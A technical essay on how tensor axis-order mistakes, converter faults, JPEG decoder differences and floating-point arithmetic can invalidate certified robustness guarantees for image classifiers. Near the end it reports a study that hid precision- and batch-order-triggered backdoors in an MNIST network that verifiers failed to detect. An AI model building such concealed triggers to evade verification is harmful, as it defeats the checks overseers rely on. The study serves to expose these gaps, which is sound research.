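Suppose a program reads the NHWC line as if it were NCHW. It takes the first four values, R1 G1 B1 R2, as the red channel, the next four as green and the last four as blue. If all four pixels are the brick red used earlier, (200, 50, 40), the program gets (200, 50, 40), (50, 40, 200), (40, 200, 50) and (200, 50, 40), so the second pixel turns blue and the third turns green.

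Reading a 32 by 32 colour image in the wrong axis order can move a value to a distant pixel and a different colour channel. Counting from zero, position 1000 of the image's 3,072 values is green under NHWC and belongs to pixel 333 (1000 = 3 × 333 + 1), which is in row 10, column 13. Under NCHW, the first 1,024 values are all red, so the same position holds the red value in row 31, column 8 (1000 = 32 × 31 + 8).

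If a program reads a photograph stored as NHWC as if it were NCHW, the top third of the photograph fills the red channel, the middle third the green and the bottom third the blue, with each original row split across three new ones. If it reads NCHW data as NHWC, each new pixel consists of three neighbouring values of one colour, so the result is almost grey and looks like a three-by-three grid of small copies of the photograph. A person would notice either error immediately, but only by displaying the tensor as an image.

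### Transposing, reshaping and memory format

Three operations are easy to confuse because each seems to convert one layout to the other.

Transposing an image array reorders its axes and moves each value to the matching position, so it is the correct way to convert between layouts. For example, transposing an array of shape (32, 32, 3) to (3, 32, 32) moves the value at [10, 13, 1] to [1, 10, 13], where it is still the green value of the same pixel.

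Reshaping keeps the values in the same order and changes only the sizes of the axes. In a (32, 32, 3) array, the value at [10, 13, 1] is at position 1000. After a reshape to (3, 32, 32), that position has the index [0, 31, 8], so a program treats the value as red. The reshaped array has the same shape as a correctly transposed one, but the picture is scrambled.

Changing a tensor's memory format rearranges its values in memory without changing the logical order of its axes. PyTorch's `channels_last` format is one example, often used to make convolutions faster. For each axis, PyTorch stores a stride, which is how many elements apart neighbouring values are in memory. For one 32 by 32 colour image, the strides are normally 1,024 for the channel, 32 for the row and 1 for the column. With `channels_last`, they become 1, 96 and 3. The shape is still (1, 3, 32, 32), and the index [0, 1, 10, 13]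 still returns the same green value.

The memory format is therefore harmless as long as every program reads the tensor through PyTorch's indexing. But if C++ code copies the tensor's raw memory into another runtime's input buffer, it copies NHWC data, even though the tensor's printed shape is NCHW.

Converting NCHW to NHWC rotates the last three axes, so applying the same transposition twice by mistake gives the order batch, width, channel, height. It takes three applications to restore the original order, whereas two red-blue swaps cancel out.

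### When a shape check catches the error

A check on the shape compares sizes, and it can detect an axis error only if the sizes differ.

| Error | Network takes | Program supplies | Caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour image not transposed | (1, 3, 224, 224) | (1, 224, 224, 3) | Yes |
| Colour image reshaped to fit | (1, 3, 224, 224) | (1, 3, 224, 224) | No |
| Flattened image in the wrong order | 3,072 values | 3,072 values | No |
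| Height and width exchanged, square image | (1, 3, 224, 224) | (1, 3, 224, 224) | No |
| Height and width exchanged, flexible sizes | (1, 3, any, any) | (1, 3, 640, 480) | No |

Flattened inputs are common in verification because many verifiers started with fully connected networks, which take a list of numbers. One benchmark in the 2026 competition, from the team behind the verifier CORA, uses such networks for three datasets of small images, two of them in colour. The colour networks take 3,072 numbers and accept them in any order without an error.

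Swapping height and width reflects the image across its diagonal, the same transformation specified by one of the eight EXIF orientation values. Colours and textures survive, so the network may still recognise some objects. Networks that accept variable input sizes do not reject the swapped image, even when it is not square. According to ONNX, each dimension of a shape in an ONNX file is either a constant or a symbolic name. A developer can name two dimensions "height" and "width", but the software cannot check whether the 640 it receives is the height.

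ONNX's *Semantics of Shape Annotations* describes a model's declared input sizes as preconditions that the caller is responsible for meeting. Even a perfect check of those preconditions would miss the last four errors in the table.

Greyscale images are the exception, because with one channel both formulas give the same position. *Error message during optimization stage*, a post by andre.koehler in a forum for users of Hailo's AI chips, describes a model whose input the conversion software changed from (batch, 1, 224, 224) to (batch, 224, 224, 1). The user complained that the software gave no notice of the change and that vague error messages made it slow to discover. The order in memory stayed the same, so a program that passed raw values would have been unaffected, but with three channels it would have sent a scrambled picture.

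### The flatten step inside the network

Layout also matters in the middle of a network. Convolutional layers produce a stack of small grids, one per channel. Older designs then flatten this stack into a list for a dense layer, which has a separate weight for each pair of input and output. A number's position in the list determines which weights multiply it.

VGG-16 is a good example. Its last grids measure 7 by 7 and there are 512 of them, which gives a list of 25,088 numbers. The value in channel 100, row 3, column 4 goes to position

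Take a single 7 × 7 feature map with 512 channels, and count all indices and offsets from zero. The value at channel 100, row 3, column 4 is stored at offset 100 × 49 + 3 × 7 + 4 = 4,925 under NCHW, and at offset (3 × 7 + 4) × 512 + 100 = 12,900 under NHWC.

If a converter changes the convolutional layers from NCHW to NHWC but copies the dense layer unchanged, the value at position 12,900 is multiplied by weights trained for a different channel and location. The flattened list still has 25,088 entries, so the mismatch raises no error. The converter can fix this by reordering the dense layer's weights, moving those at position 4,925 to position 12,900 and so on for the rest, or by transposing the tensor back to NCHW just before the flatten step and leaving the weights unchanged.

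With 4,096 outputs, the dense layer has about 103 million weights, roughly three quarters of the network's 138 million parameters. Newer designs such as ResNet mostly avoid the problem because they average each grid to a single number before the dense layer. The dense layer then receives one number per channel, in the same order under both layouts.

A certificate for the original network also holds for a correctly converted one, apart from rounding, if the input is transposed too. If the converter omitted the permutation, the deployed network computes a different function, and the certificate does not apply even when the image is decoded perfectly.

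### How a verification file refers to a pixel

Each specification file in the verification competition sets limits on the network's inputs in a language called VNN-LIB. Files in version 1.0 typically call the inputs X_0, X_1, X_2 and so on. If the original value of X_1000 were 0.5 and the radius were 2/255, the file would require X_1000 to lie between about 0.492 and 0.508. The file doesn't record that X_1000 is a green value or which pixel it belongs to, so a reader has to work that out from the shape of the network's input and a rule for numbering the values.

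The published rule is inconsistent. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, allow two notations. The one they recommend gives a separate index for each axis, such as X_0-1-10-13. The other, "unrolled" notation uses a single number, which they say follows row-major order, meaning that the last axis changes fastest. Both address formulas above work this way. But the formula they print is

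k = i₁ + d₁·i₂ + d₁·d₂·i₃ + …,

where the i's are the indices and the d's the sizes of the axes. Here the first axis changes fastest, which is column-major order. The text and the formula agree only for tensors in which at most one axis is longer than 1. For a 32 by 32 colour image, the choice of layout and the choice of rule give four meanings for the same name:

| Network input | Numbering rule | X_1000 |
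|---|---|---|
| NCHW | Row-major, as in the text | Red, row 31, column 8 |
| NHWC | Row-major, as in the text | Green, row 10, column 13 |
| NCHW | Column-major, as in the formula | Green, row 13, column 10 |
| NHWC | Column-major, as in the formula | Red, row 8, column 31 |

The formula is probably a slip, and Python programs will normally follow the text because NumPy flattens arrays in row-major order. However, two of the tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and CORA, require MATLAB, which stores arrays in column-major order. According to NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support*, the tool's loading function turns a specification into one vector of lower bounds and one of upper bounds. A MATLAB program that reshapes a row-major NCHW vector to 32 by 32 by 3 gets the colours right but swaps height and width, so it has to swap them back.

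Version 1.0 also had no formal grammar. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that verifiers ended up with incompatible variants of the language. Ladner and colleagues report that each team had to write its own parser, the code that reads the file, and that the parsers differed subtly in what they accepted.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 changes

Version 2.0 came out in December 2025. A file now starts by declaring the type and shape of every input, for example `float32 [1,3,224,224]`. It then refers to each value by one zero-based index per axis. For an RGB image 32 pixels wide, X_1000 becomes X[0,0,31,8] if the network takes NCHW and X[0,10,13,1] if it takes NHWC.

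As Roy and colleagues define the language, every index must be smaller than the size of its axis, and the declared shape must match the shape of the ONNX model. These rules reduce the risk of axis-order mistakes. A type checker rejects X[0,10,13,1] for an input of shape [1,3,32,32] because there is no channel 10. It also rejects a file that assumes NHWC throughout when the model takes NCHW, because the shapes conflict.

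The axes still have no names. The declaration [1,3,224,224] doesn't establish that the second axis holds colours in RGB order, or that the third is height and not width. If a network has several inputs, the standard matches them to the model's inputs by their order in the file, not by name. Images from two cameras could therefore be swapped without an error if they are the same size.

The checker can compare a specification with the network but not with the original photograph. Suppose a script loads an image as a (32, 32, 3) array, reshapes it to (3, 32, 32) when it should have transposed it, and then writes out limits for every X[0,c,h,w]. All the indices are valid and the shape is right, so the checker can't detect that the file describes a region around a scrambled picture.

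Adoption has been quick. Every benchmark in the competition's regular track came in both 1.0 and 2.0 versions in 2026, and the organisers aim to drop 1.0 next year. Developers also have a practical reason to switch, since Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, offered ready-made parsers that ran between 2 and 1,000 times faster than those in some existing verifiers. A shared parser should at least make tools read the same index in the same way.

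### A uniform box around a scrambled picture

A specification for a largest-change radius is a list of intervals of equal width. Rearranging the values of the reference image rearranges the intervals but doesn't change their number, widths or overall range of brightness. As with the red-blue swap, the region keeps its size and shape, and a verifier can prove a correct theorem about it.

Whether anyone notices the error may depend on the label in the specification. If the specification uses the photograph's true label and the network misclassifies the scrambled picture, verification fails immediately, because the scrambled picture is the centre of the region and is itself a counterexample. If a script instead uses the network's prediction for the scrambled picture as the label, the centre satisfies the specification and the verifier may well prove the property.

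A high failure rate is a weak warning sign, because some benchmarks have one anyway. On the CORA benchmark, the two best verifiers found counterexamples for 127 of 180 instances and proved only 25. Preparing other benchmarks would probably expose a scrambled centre. For one set of vision transformers, the proposers discarded every CIFAR-10 image for which an attack found a counterexample within a radius of 1/255. If the centres had been scrambled but the labels correct, this filter would have discarded most of the test set.

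An axis error is more damaging when a specification treats some pixels differently from others, because it changes the shape of the region as well as its centre. The competition's VGG-16 benchmark includes properties that allow changes to a single, randomly chosen pixel. In a 32 by 32 image stored as NHWC, the three colour values of the pixel in row 10, column 13 are at positions 999 to 1001. Under NCHW, these positions hold the red values of three neighbouring pixels in row 31, so a property meant to cover any recolouring of one pixel would instead cover changes to the red values of those three.

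### Has anyone documented such an error in a verifier?

The main text of the 2026 competition report mentions no layout error in a benchmark or tool. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because the report gives each tool only a few paragraphs and developers normally record bugs in their own repositories, as the α,β-CROWN, Marabou and ERAN teams do. The 2023 description of VNN-LIB has a documented layout error, an inconsistent formula in a definition, but Demarchi and colleagues do not link it to any wrong result.

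The competition can catch some layout errors inside a verifier. A tool that claims to have found a counterexample must supply the input tensor, and the organisers run the network on it. If the tool had mixed up the axes, the tensor would often fail to break the property. In 2026, this check exposed a different counterexample-handling mistake in a new entrant called Agate. The tool received 955 penalties for incorrect results or missing counterexamples, and its developer traced the invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that processed them.

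A false proof is harder to catch because it comes with no tensor to test, so another tool has to find a valid counterexample for the same instance. The α,β-CROWN team's SoundnessBench helps by including hidden counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. Its networks include steps that flatten grids into lists, so a verifier that flattened them in the wrong order might report a proof of a property known to be false.

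None of this helps if the specification file was already wrong. All the verifiers then read the same scrambled centre, so their results can agree.

### What converters do to layout

Teams often certify a network in one format and run it in another, such as when they move it from PyTorch to a phone. The converter then has to determine what each axis represents. In August 2022, a user of Qualcomm's conversion software reported in *snpe-pytorch-to-dlc ignores --input_layout argument* that it treated every input as NCHW and added a step to rearrange it to NHWC. Setting the option that declares an input to be already NHWC did not change the output file.

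A converter that assumes the wrong axis order can change the input shape the application has to supply. Suppose a network takes NHWC images of shape (1, 192, 256, 3). A converter that assumes NCHW interprets this as 192 channels, 256 rows and 3 columns. If it then rearranges the model's input from the assumed NCHW to NHWC, the new shape is (1, 256, 3, 192). The converted model can still be correct if the application rearranges its images to match. But both shapes hold 147,456 values, so a length check won't catch an application that still passes a raw buffer in the old order.

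In *DeltaNN*, Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2023) measured how often converting a classifier between frameworks changes its answers. They converted MobileNetV2, ResNet101 and InceptionV3 between PyTorch, Keras, TensorFlow and TensorFlow Lite (for small devices), and compared the top label before and after conversion on 5,500 ImageNet pictures. Of the 36 conversions, 11 crashed, 10 left every label unchanged and 15 changed at least some labels. In 11 of those 15, the labels differed for more than 35% of the pictures. The worst conversion, ResNet101 from TensorFlow Lite to Keras, changed every label.

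Reading the axes in the wrong order could produce a result like that, but so could many other faults, and Louloudakis and colleagues did not trace its cause. They investigated one conversion in detail, InceptionV3 from TensorFlow to TensorFlow Lite, which changed 4% of the labels. The converter had altered the network's weights by 0.0003 on average and 0.011 at most. Restoring the original weights removed all the differences, so neither layout nor preprocessing had caused them.

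Some of the results suggest that converters can handle layout well. Conversions between PyTorch and either TensorFlow or TensorFlow Lite introduced no errors, although PyTorch uses a different default layout from the other two. Compiling the networks at three levels of optimisation also changed no labels, although this process can rearrange tensors in memory.

Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues reported a worse result for the same conversion route in an earlier workshop paper, *Assessing Robustness of Image Recognition Models to Changes in the Computational Environment* (2022). When they converted ResNet101 from PyTorch to TensorFlow Lite through ONNX and TensorFlow, 37% of labels changed. They suggested that differences in how frameworks implement operations might be the cause, but did not test whether layout was. The paper's higher figure of 57%, for MobileNetV2, overstates the effect of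 conversion because it compares the converted network with TensorFlow's official version, which had different weights from the start.

Neither study can establish how common layout and preprocessing faults are. Both used each model's recommended preprocessing, which is sensible for isolating the converter but excludes mistakes an application developer might make. All the networks they tested average each grid to one number before the final dense layer, so a converter that failed to permute flattened weights would not have been detected. Testing for that fault would require a network like VGG-16.

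## How far from the certified region does the served input fall?

For each photograph b, let d = ‖Q(b) − P(b)‖ be the distance between the tensors from the serving and reference pipelines. If d is at most r, a certificate of radius r still covers the served tensor and leaves a certified radius of r − d around it. If d is larger than r, the certificate proves nothing about the served tensor. Small rounding differences can stay within the usual radii, but differences at colour edges often exceed them, and swapped colour channels or tensor axes almost always do.

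### The coverage rule

The rule follows from the triangle inequality, which states that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Let z be any tensor within r − d of Q(b). Then

‖z − P(b)‖ ≤ ‖z − Q(b)‖ + ‖Q(b) − P(b)‖ ≤ (r − d) + d = r.

So z lies in the certified region around P(b), and f gives it the same class as P(b). Q(b) is one such z. The argument works for both the largest-change and the Euclidean distance, as long as r and d use the same distance and scale.

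The served tensor can move further than r − d in some directions without leaving the certified region. Suppose a largest-change certificate has a radius of 8 levels, and the decoders differ most on a value that the reference decoder returns as 100 and the serving decoder returns as 103. The region runs from 92 to 108 for this value, so it can still rise by 5 levels or fall by 11. A value on which the decoders agree can move by 8 levels either way. The guaranteed radius around the served tensor is 5 levels, because the value with the largest discrepancy can rise by only that much.

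A served tensor outside the certified region may still get the right label. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe a certified radius as a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. The true distance can be much larger. They also note that adversarial changes rarely occur by chance unless they are large.

A linear classifier has a flat boundary, so only the part of a change perpendicular to that boundary can affect the prediction. If an image has n values and a change of length d has a random direction, that part is typically about d/√n. A 256 by 256 colour image has 196,608 values, so a random change of length 4.6 typically moves it only about 0.01 towards the boundary. This is a rough guide at best, since real networks have curved boundaries and decoder differences follow the colour edges in the picture.

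### Decoder differences and Euclidean radii

Beneš and colleagues reported the differences between JPEG decoders as PSNR, which converts directly to Euclidean distance. On the 0-to-1 scale, the root-mean-square difference is 10^(−PSNR/20), and multiplying it by √n gives

d = √n · 10^(−PSNR/20).

For their colour images, √n is about 443.4. The median of 49.00 decibels between libjpeg-turbo and libjpeg 7 to 9 therefore gives 443.4 × 0.00355, or about 1.57. The same conversion for their other comparisons gives these distances:

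| Decoders compared | Small difference (95th percentile of PSNR) | Median | Large difference (5th percentile of PSNR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| libjpeg 6b and turbo against 7 to 9 | 0.47 | 1.57 | 4.64 |
| *islow* against *ifast* | 1.39 | 2.19 | 2.39 |
| *islow* against *float* | 0.47 | 0.78 | 1.01 |
| libjpeg 7 to 9 against 9a to 9e | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.038 |

A pair of decoded images must reach about 59 decibels to lie within a Euclidean radius of 0.5. In the first comparison, only the most similar pairs do. The percentiles evidently exclude images that decoded identically, because 733 of the 1,000 did so in the last comparison. Including the ten that decoded identically in the first comparison, at least about 60 of the 1,000 photographs stay within 0.5. The total is probably not much higher, since the median distance is three times the radius.

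Certificates also use radii smaller and larger than 0.5. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports certified accuracy at Euclidean radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 on small images, and at 36/255 and 1 on ImageNet. A Euclidean radius of 36/255, or 0.14, limits the combined change across the whole image, so changing a single value by 36 levels would reach it. These fractions are easy to mistake for largest-change radii, which limit each value separately. A distance of 0.47 exceeds 108/255, or 0.42, and the median distance in the first comparison exceeds 1.

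Switching from *islow* to *ifast* moves nearly every image outside a certified radius of 1, although the two methods differ only in their arithmetic. The refined colour conversion in libjpeg 9a leaves the median affected image a margin of about 0.49 within a certified radius of 0.5.

These distances may not match those in a current system. Beneš and colleagues compared crops of 256 by 256 pixels straight after decoding, but many pipelines shrink a photograph before passing it to the network. Shrinking reduces n, and averaging neighbouring pixels can cancel part of the difference. Cropping alone, to 224 by 224 pixels with the same average difference, would lower the median distance only from 1.57 to 1.38. The library versions are also old. If both pipelines run recent versions of libjpeg-turbo with the same settings, d may be zero for ordinary photographs.

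### What PSNR leaves open

PSNR gives only a lower bound on the largest-change distance, because the largest difference in an image can't be smaller than the root-mean-square difference. At the 5th percentile of PSNR in the first comparison, the root-mean-square difference is about 2.7 levels. Decoders return whole numbers, so at least one value must differ by 3 levels or more. A certificate with a radius of 2/255 therefore doesn't cover the served image for about one photograph in twenty, though a radius of 8/255 might still cover some of these.

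At the median, the root-mean-square difference is 0.9 levels, which establishes only that some value differs by at least one level. Two very different patterns would give the same figure:

- About 161,000 of the 196,608 values differ by one level. A certificate of 1/255 covers the served image.
- About 205 values differ by 28 levels and the rest agree. A certificate of 8/255 does not cover it.

The real pattern is probably closer to a few large differences than to many small ones, because chroma upsampling causes most of the disagreement, mostly at colour edges. But Beneš and colleagues did not publish the largest change in each image.

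Decoding and resizing can change pixel values by more than one level, the maximum given in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021). If one level were the limit, PSNR could never fall below 48.1 decibels, but Beneš and colleagues found values below 40. The comparison of TensorFlow with other Python packages described earlier also showed differences of up to 5 levels. Wang and colleagues' own resizing examples include a synthetic image that one library turns entirely black and another entirely white.

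### Edges, swaps and axes on one scale

The red edge described earlier is small enough to calculate by hand. In each row of pixels, switching from copying to the triangle filter changes two pixels, each by 28 levels in red and 14 in green. The Euclidean distance for one row is

√(2 × (28² + 14²)) / 255 ≈ 0.174,

and for an edge h pixels tall it is 0.174 · √h. An edge 8 pixels tall stays just within a radius of 0.5, and one 9 pixels tall falls outside it.

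For an axis error, a rough estimate is enough. Reading NHWC data as NCHW replaces nearly every value with an almost unrelated one from the same image. If the image's values have a standard deviation of s, the root-mean-square difference between unrelated values is √2 · s. With s = 0.2, or about 51 levels, the Euclidean distance is √2 × 0.2 × 443.4, or about 125. The table compares the mismatches for a 256 by 256 colour image:

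| Mismatch | Largest change | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Refined colour conversion in libjpeg 9a, median affected image | Probably 1 level | 0.014 |
| Copying against triangle filter, red edge 9 pixels tall | 28 levels | 0.52 |
| The same edge over the full height | 28 levels | 2.78 |
| Red and blue swapped, differing by 20 levels at every pixel | 20 levels | 28 |
| NHWC read as NCHW | Close to the image's full range | About 125 |

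The choice of distance affects which mismatches look serious. The largest change to any value is smaller for the mild red-blue swap than for the colour edge, but the swap's Euclidean distance is ten times as large because it affects the whole picture. The one-level rounding difference is half of a largest-change radius of 2/255 but less than 3% of a Euclidean radius of 0.5. A team can't convert one distance into the other without knowing how many values changed and by how much.

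### What the mismatch does to different guarantees

Many verification results are certificates computed in advance for particular test images. They rarely apply to a photograph that a user uploads, even if the verified and deployed pipelines are identical. By the estimate above, two unrelated photographs of this size are also about 125 apart, so a new photograph falls far outside the certified region around a test image. For a deployed system, such certificates are mainly evidence about how the network behaves on similar pictures.

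Certified accuracy turns that evidence into a statistic about a population of tensors, so replacing P with Q changes what it describes. The coverage rule shows how much of the result carries over. If d is at most δ for all but a share p of photographs, then

certified accuracy through Q at radius r − δ ≥ certified accuracy through P at radius r − p.

The share p is subtracted from the accuracy, not from the radius. Every photograph that passes through P and has a small enough d also passes through Q with the smaller radius, so the accuracy can fall by at most p.

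Hu and colleagues report 22.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1. Between libjpeg 9 and 9a, d exceeded 0.038 for about 1.3% of all photographs in Beneš and colleagues' data. If the pipelines differed only as these two versions do, and ImageNet photographs behaved the same way, at least 21.1% certified accuracy would remain at a radius of 0.96. If the pipelines instead differed as libjpeg-turbo and libjpeg 7 do, d would exceed 1 for more than half of the photographs, so the bound would fall below zero and guarantee nothing.

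Benchmarks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, two of the most popular datasets, can't reveal this loss. Both datasets come as raw arrays of pixel values, so verification experiments on them never run an image decoder. The resulting certified accuracy may be correct, but it provides no evidence about JPEG files. Axis order mistakes are still possible with both datasets, as are channel order mistakes with CIFAR-10.

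#### Certificates at run time

A system can avoid the gap between P(b) and Q(b) by computing a certificate for each served tensor. Some networks make this cheap because their design limits how fast their scores can change. If the scores change by at most L times the Euclidean distance between two inputs, Brau and colleagues give the radius as

R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

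One run of the network produces the scores. With L = 1 and top scores of 3.2 and 2.5, the radius is about 0.49.

Randomized smoothing works with more kinds of network but takes far more computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 noisy copies each took over 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per image. *RRISE* replaces most of this work with a second network that predicts the result, and uses a one-time calibration to turn the predictions into certified radii. Such calibration normally assumes that new inputs resemble the calibration set. If a team calibrates with tensors from P but serves tensors from Q, the mismatch could undermine even a run-time guarantee.

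The program that computes the radius must also be correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes an error in an earlier certifier that could produce invalid certificates when a network gave several labels equal scores. The paper's own certifier has a machine-checked proof.

A run-time certificate can be valid even when the network receives the wrong picture. Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable but not that it is correct. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme example of a smoothed classifier that returns the same label with probability 0.75 for every input. With two labels and noise of standard deviation 0.25, every input gets a certified radius of about 0.17, however inaccurate the classifier is. A photograph with swapped colours or scrambled axes can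 likewise be misclassified with a large certified radius.

#### Guarantees without a reference image

Some guarantees cover every input at once. Cullen and colleagues describe a global form of robustness in which a network may abstain, or return no label. For any two inputs within a distance ε of each other, the network either gives both the same label or abstains on at least one. This suits the two-pipeline problem because, if d is at most ε, P(b) and Q(b) can never receive different labels, even if nobody certified that photograph in advance. The system's behaviour can still change, since the network may label one tensor and abstain on the other.

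A verifier can also prove a property, such as an upper limit on a steering command, for all tensors with values from 0 to 1. Any pipeline that scales its pixels to that range satisfies the condition, even if it scrambles the picture. But such a property can't depend on what the picture shows.

Preprocessing can matter even when the verified network takes only grey images. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) describes a small network that locates the centre of a track. To make verification practical, a separate step first shrinks each colour photograph and converts it to grey. Swapping red and blue before that conversion would still change the grey values.

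### Widening the certified region

If a team can prove that d never exceeds δ, it can certify the network at a radius of r + δ around P(b). The coverage rule then guarantees a certified radius of at least r around Q(b). Proving the bound on d and certifying the larger region both take extra work.

Rounding differences can realistically be bounded. Suppose two decoders use the same upsampling filter and rounding rules, and their brightness and colour samples never differ by more than one level. As calculated earlier, blue can then differ by up to about 2.8 levels before rounding, and red and green by less. After rounding, no channel can differ by more than 3 levels. To guarantee a largest-change radius of 2/255 around the served image, the team therefore needs a certificate with a radius of 5/255 around the reference image.

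The one-level limit on the samples still needs a proof, because the JPEG compliance test doesn't establish it. Beneš and colleagues suggest analysing the decoders' code with interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value each calculation can produce. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) does something similar for a neural network that reconstructs images from a received signal, carrying bounds through the decoder to obtain a certified interval for the average reconstruction error. A libjpeg decoder is a different kind of program, and a limit on the average error would not by itself give a useful limit on the largest error.

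With Euclidean certificates, even a one-level bound is expensive. On a 32 by 32 colour image, a difference of one level in every value amounts to a distance of about 55/255. To keep a radius of 36/255, the team needs a certificate of about 91/255. One of Hu and colleagues' networks shows what this would cost on CIFAR-10:

| Euclidean radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| 36/255 | 73.2% |
| 72/255 | 58.8% |
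| 108/255 | 43.3% |

The wider certificate would reduce certified accuracy from 73.2% to between 43.3% and 58.8%. On a 224 by 224 image, the same one-level bound gives a distance of 1.52, which exceeds the largest ImageNet radius that Hu and colleagues report. Training for a larger radius can also reduce ordinary accuracy. Hu and colleagues' best ImageNet network for a radius of 36/255 classifies 57.0% of images correctly, compared with 41.0% for the one trained for a radius of 1.

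Widening the region does not work for a change of upsampling filter. If a single Cb sample of 255 is surrounded by samples of 0, copying keeps the 255, while the triangle filter reduces it to about 143, which changes blue by 198 levels. Few photographs contain this pattern, but a proven bound for all files has to allow for it. A team could instead measure d for each file, but that requires running the reference decoder, whose output the system could then give directly to the network.

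Widening the certified region enough to cover a red-blue swap can be mathematically impossible. Swapping the brick-red pixel requires a radius of 160 levels. A largest-change region with a radius of only 128 levels already contains a uniform mid-grey picture, whatever image lies at its centre, because every pixel value from 0 to 255 is within 127.5 levels of the midpoint. If two images with different labels both had certificates of that size, the classifier would have to give the mid-grey picture both labels, which is impossible.

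A verifier could check two small regions instead, one around the normal image and one around the swapped image. This avoids the contradiction, but the network then has to classify both versions correctly.

### The network's own arithmetic

The argument so far relies on the deployed network computing exactly the function f in the proof. Small differences in how two pipelines scale pixels are harmless in themselves. For example, dividing by 255 and multiplying by a stored 1/255 can give 32-bit results that differ in the last binary digit, at most about 1/65,000 of a level. Differences in the arithmetic inside the network can matter more.

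Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the output of the ideal network with exact arithmetic, and practically sound if it correctly bounds the output of the deployed network. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness. Floating-point addition rounds after each step, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. Hardware, software and the number of images processed together can change that order.

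To demonstrate the problem, they hid small detectors in a network trained on MNIST. One computes

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

One detector outputs 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, where the 1 is lost to rounding. With this detector connected, the classifier had 98.11% accuracy at one precision and 0.11% at the other. Another detector responded to the order of additions. On the same GPU, the network with that detector had 0.11% accuracy when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

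Szász and colleagues ran ten verifier configurations on 100 test images. None reliably detected the precision backdoor or the hardest of the three backdoors based on the order of additions. The experiment shows that a correct proof about ideal arithmetic can fail completely for the deployed program. It used sabotaged versions of one small network, so it does not measure how often ordinary rounding invalidates a certificate.

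*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls this kind of discrepancy the implementation gap, and observes that most verification papers implicitly assume that a guarantee for an exported ONNX network extends to the original. Input and arithmetic differences can add up. If every score from the deployed network is within η of the ideal network's score, the winning label stays the same if the ideal network's margin over every other label exceeds 2η throughout the region. A verifier would therefore have to prove a margin above 2η, not just above zero.

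Szász and colleagues do not offer a practically sound verifier. They expect that such a verifier would have to make strong assumptions about the deployment, such as a fixed order of operations, and reproduce its precision and rounding exactly.

### No direct measurement

No published study appears to have compared decoder differences with certified radii. The distances above combine PSNR figures from one set of photographs with radii that other researchers certified on different images.

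The closest study is Wang and colleagues' comparison of Pillow, OpenCV, FFmpeg and DALI, which includes networks trained to resist largest-change attacks at radii from 0.5/255 to 8/255. This training doesn't prove that the networks are robust within those radii, and the study reports accuracy, not the distance between decoded images. Wang and colleagues found that the training didn't make the networks more robust to a change of decoder, and concluded that decoder noise does not belong to the class of norm-bounded perturbations. The finding doesn't support that conclusion, because any two tensors of the same shape have a measurable distance between them, and that distance can fall within a given radius whether or not the training helped.

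*SysNoise* (2023) tests the same four decoders on a wider range of networks and tasks, and also measures changes in accuracy. The newer speed benchmark by Iglovikov and Kosarevsky would be a convenient place to start measuring distances, because it converts the output of twelve current decoders to the same array format and records the package versions. A direct test would decode each photograph with two of these decoders, finish the preprocessing, and compare d with the radius certified for that photograph.

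## How often do predictions change?

In published tests, changing the JPEG decoder lowers image classifiers' accuracy by about 0.1 to 2 percentage points. Swapping red and blue lowers it by 7 to 19 points, and turning the picture on its side lowers it by 21 to 39. Most of these figures date from 2019 to 2023 and come from tests of networks that are now old. Nearly all are averages, which can fail to show changes in the predictions for individual photographs.

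### Changing the decoder

*SysNoise* has the widest set of results, from 26 networks that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. The researchers trained the networks on images prepared with NVIDIA's DALI. They then tested them on images decoded with Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg, a video tool, and recorded the loss in top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the highest-scoring label is right. In a separate test, they converted the decoded images from RGB to YUV and back with Huawei's software for its AI chips, to imitate hardware that delivers video-style buffers. The table shows seven of the networks, with losses in percentage points:

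| Network | Accuracy with DALI | Average loss with another decoder | Loss after YUV round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2-0.5 | 64.94% | 1.98 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.96% | 1.02 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.39% | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.43% | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| ViT-Base | 84.63% | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Swin-Tiny | 81.32% | 0.18 | 1.21 |
| Swin-Base | 83.54% | 0.11 | 0.97 |

ResNet-50's accuracy falls by 0.98 points on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, or about 490 fewer correct predictions. Larger networks in a family usually lose less accuracy than smaller ones.

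All 20 convolutional networks lost less than 0.3 points after the YUV round trip. The other six networks, which are vision transformers and work by splitting a picture into patches and comparing them with one another, lost between 0.46 and 1.21 points. The three Swin transformers were the least sensitive to the decoder and the most sensitive to the round trip, so a network's tolerance of one small pixel change is a poor guide to its tolerance of another. Because the round trip uses matching formulas in both directions, it doesn't measure the damage from confusing full-range with limited-range values, or BT.601 with BT.709, which would change the pixels much more.

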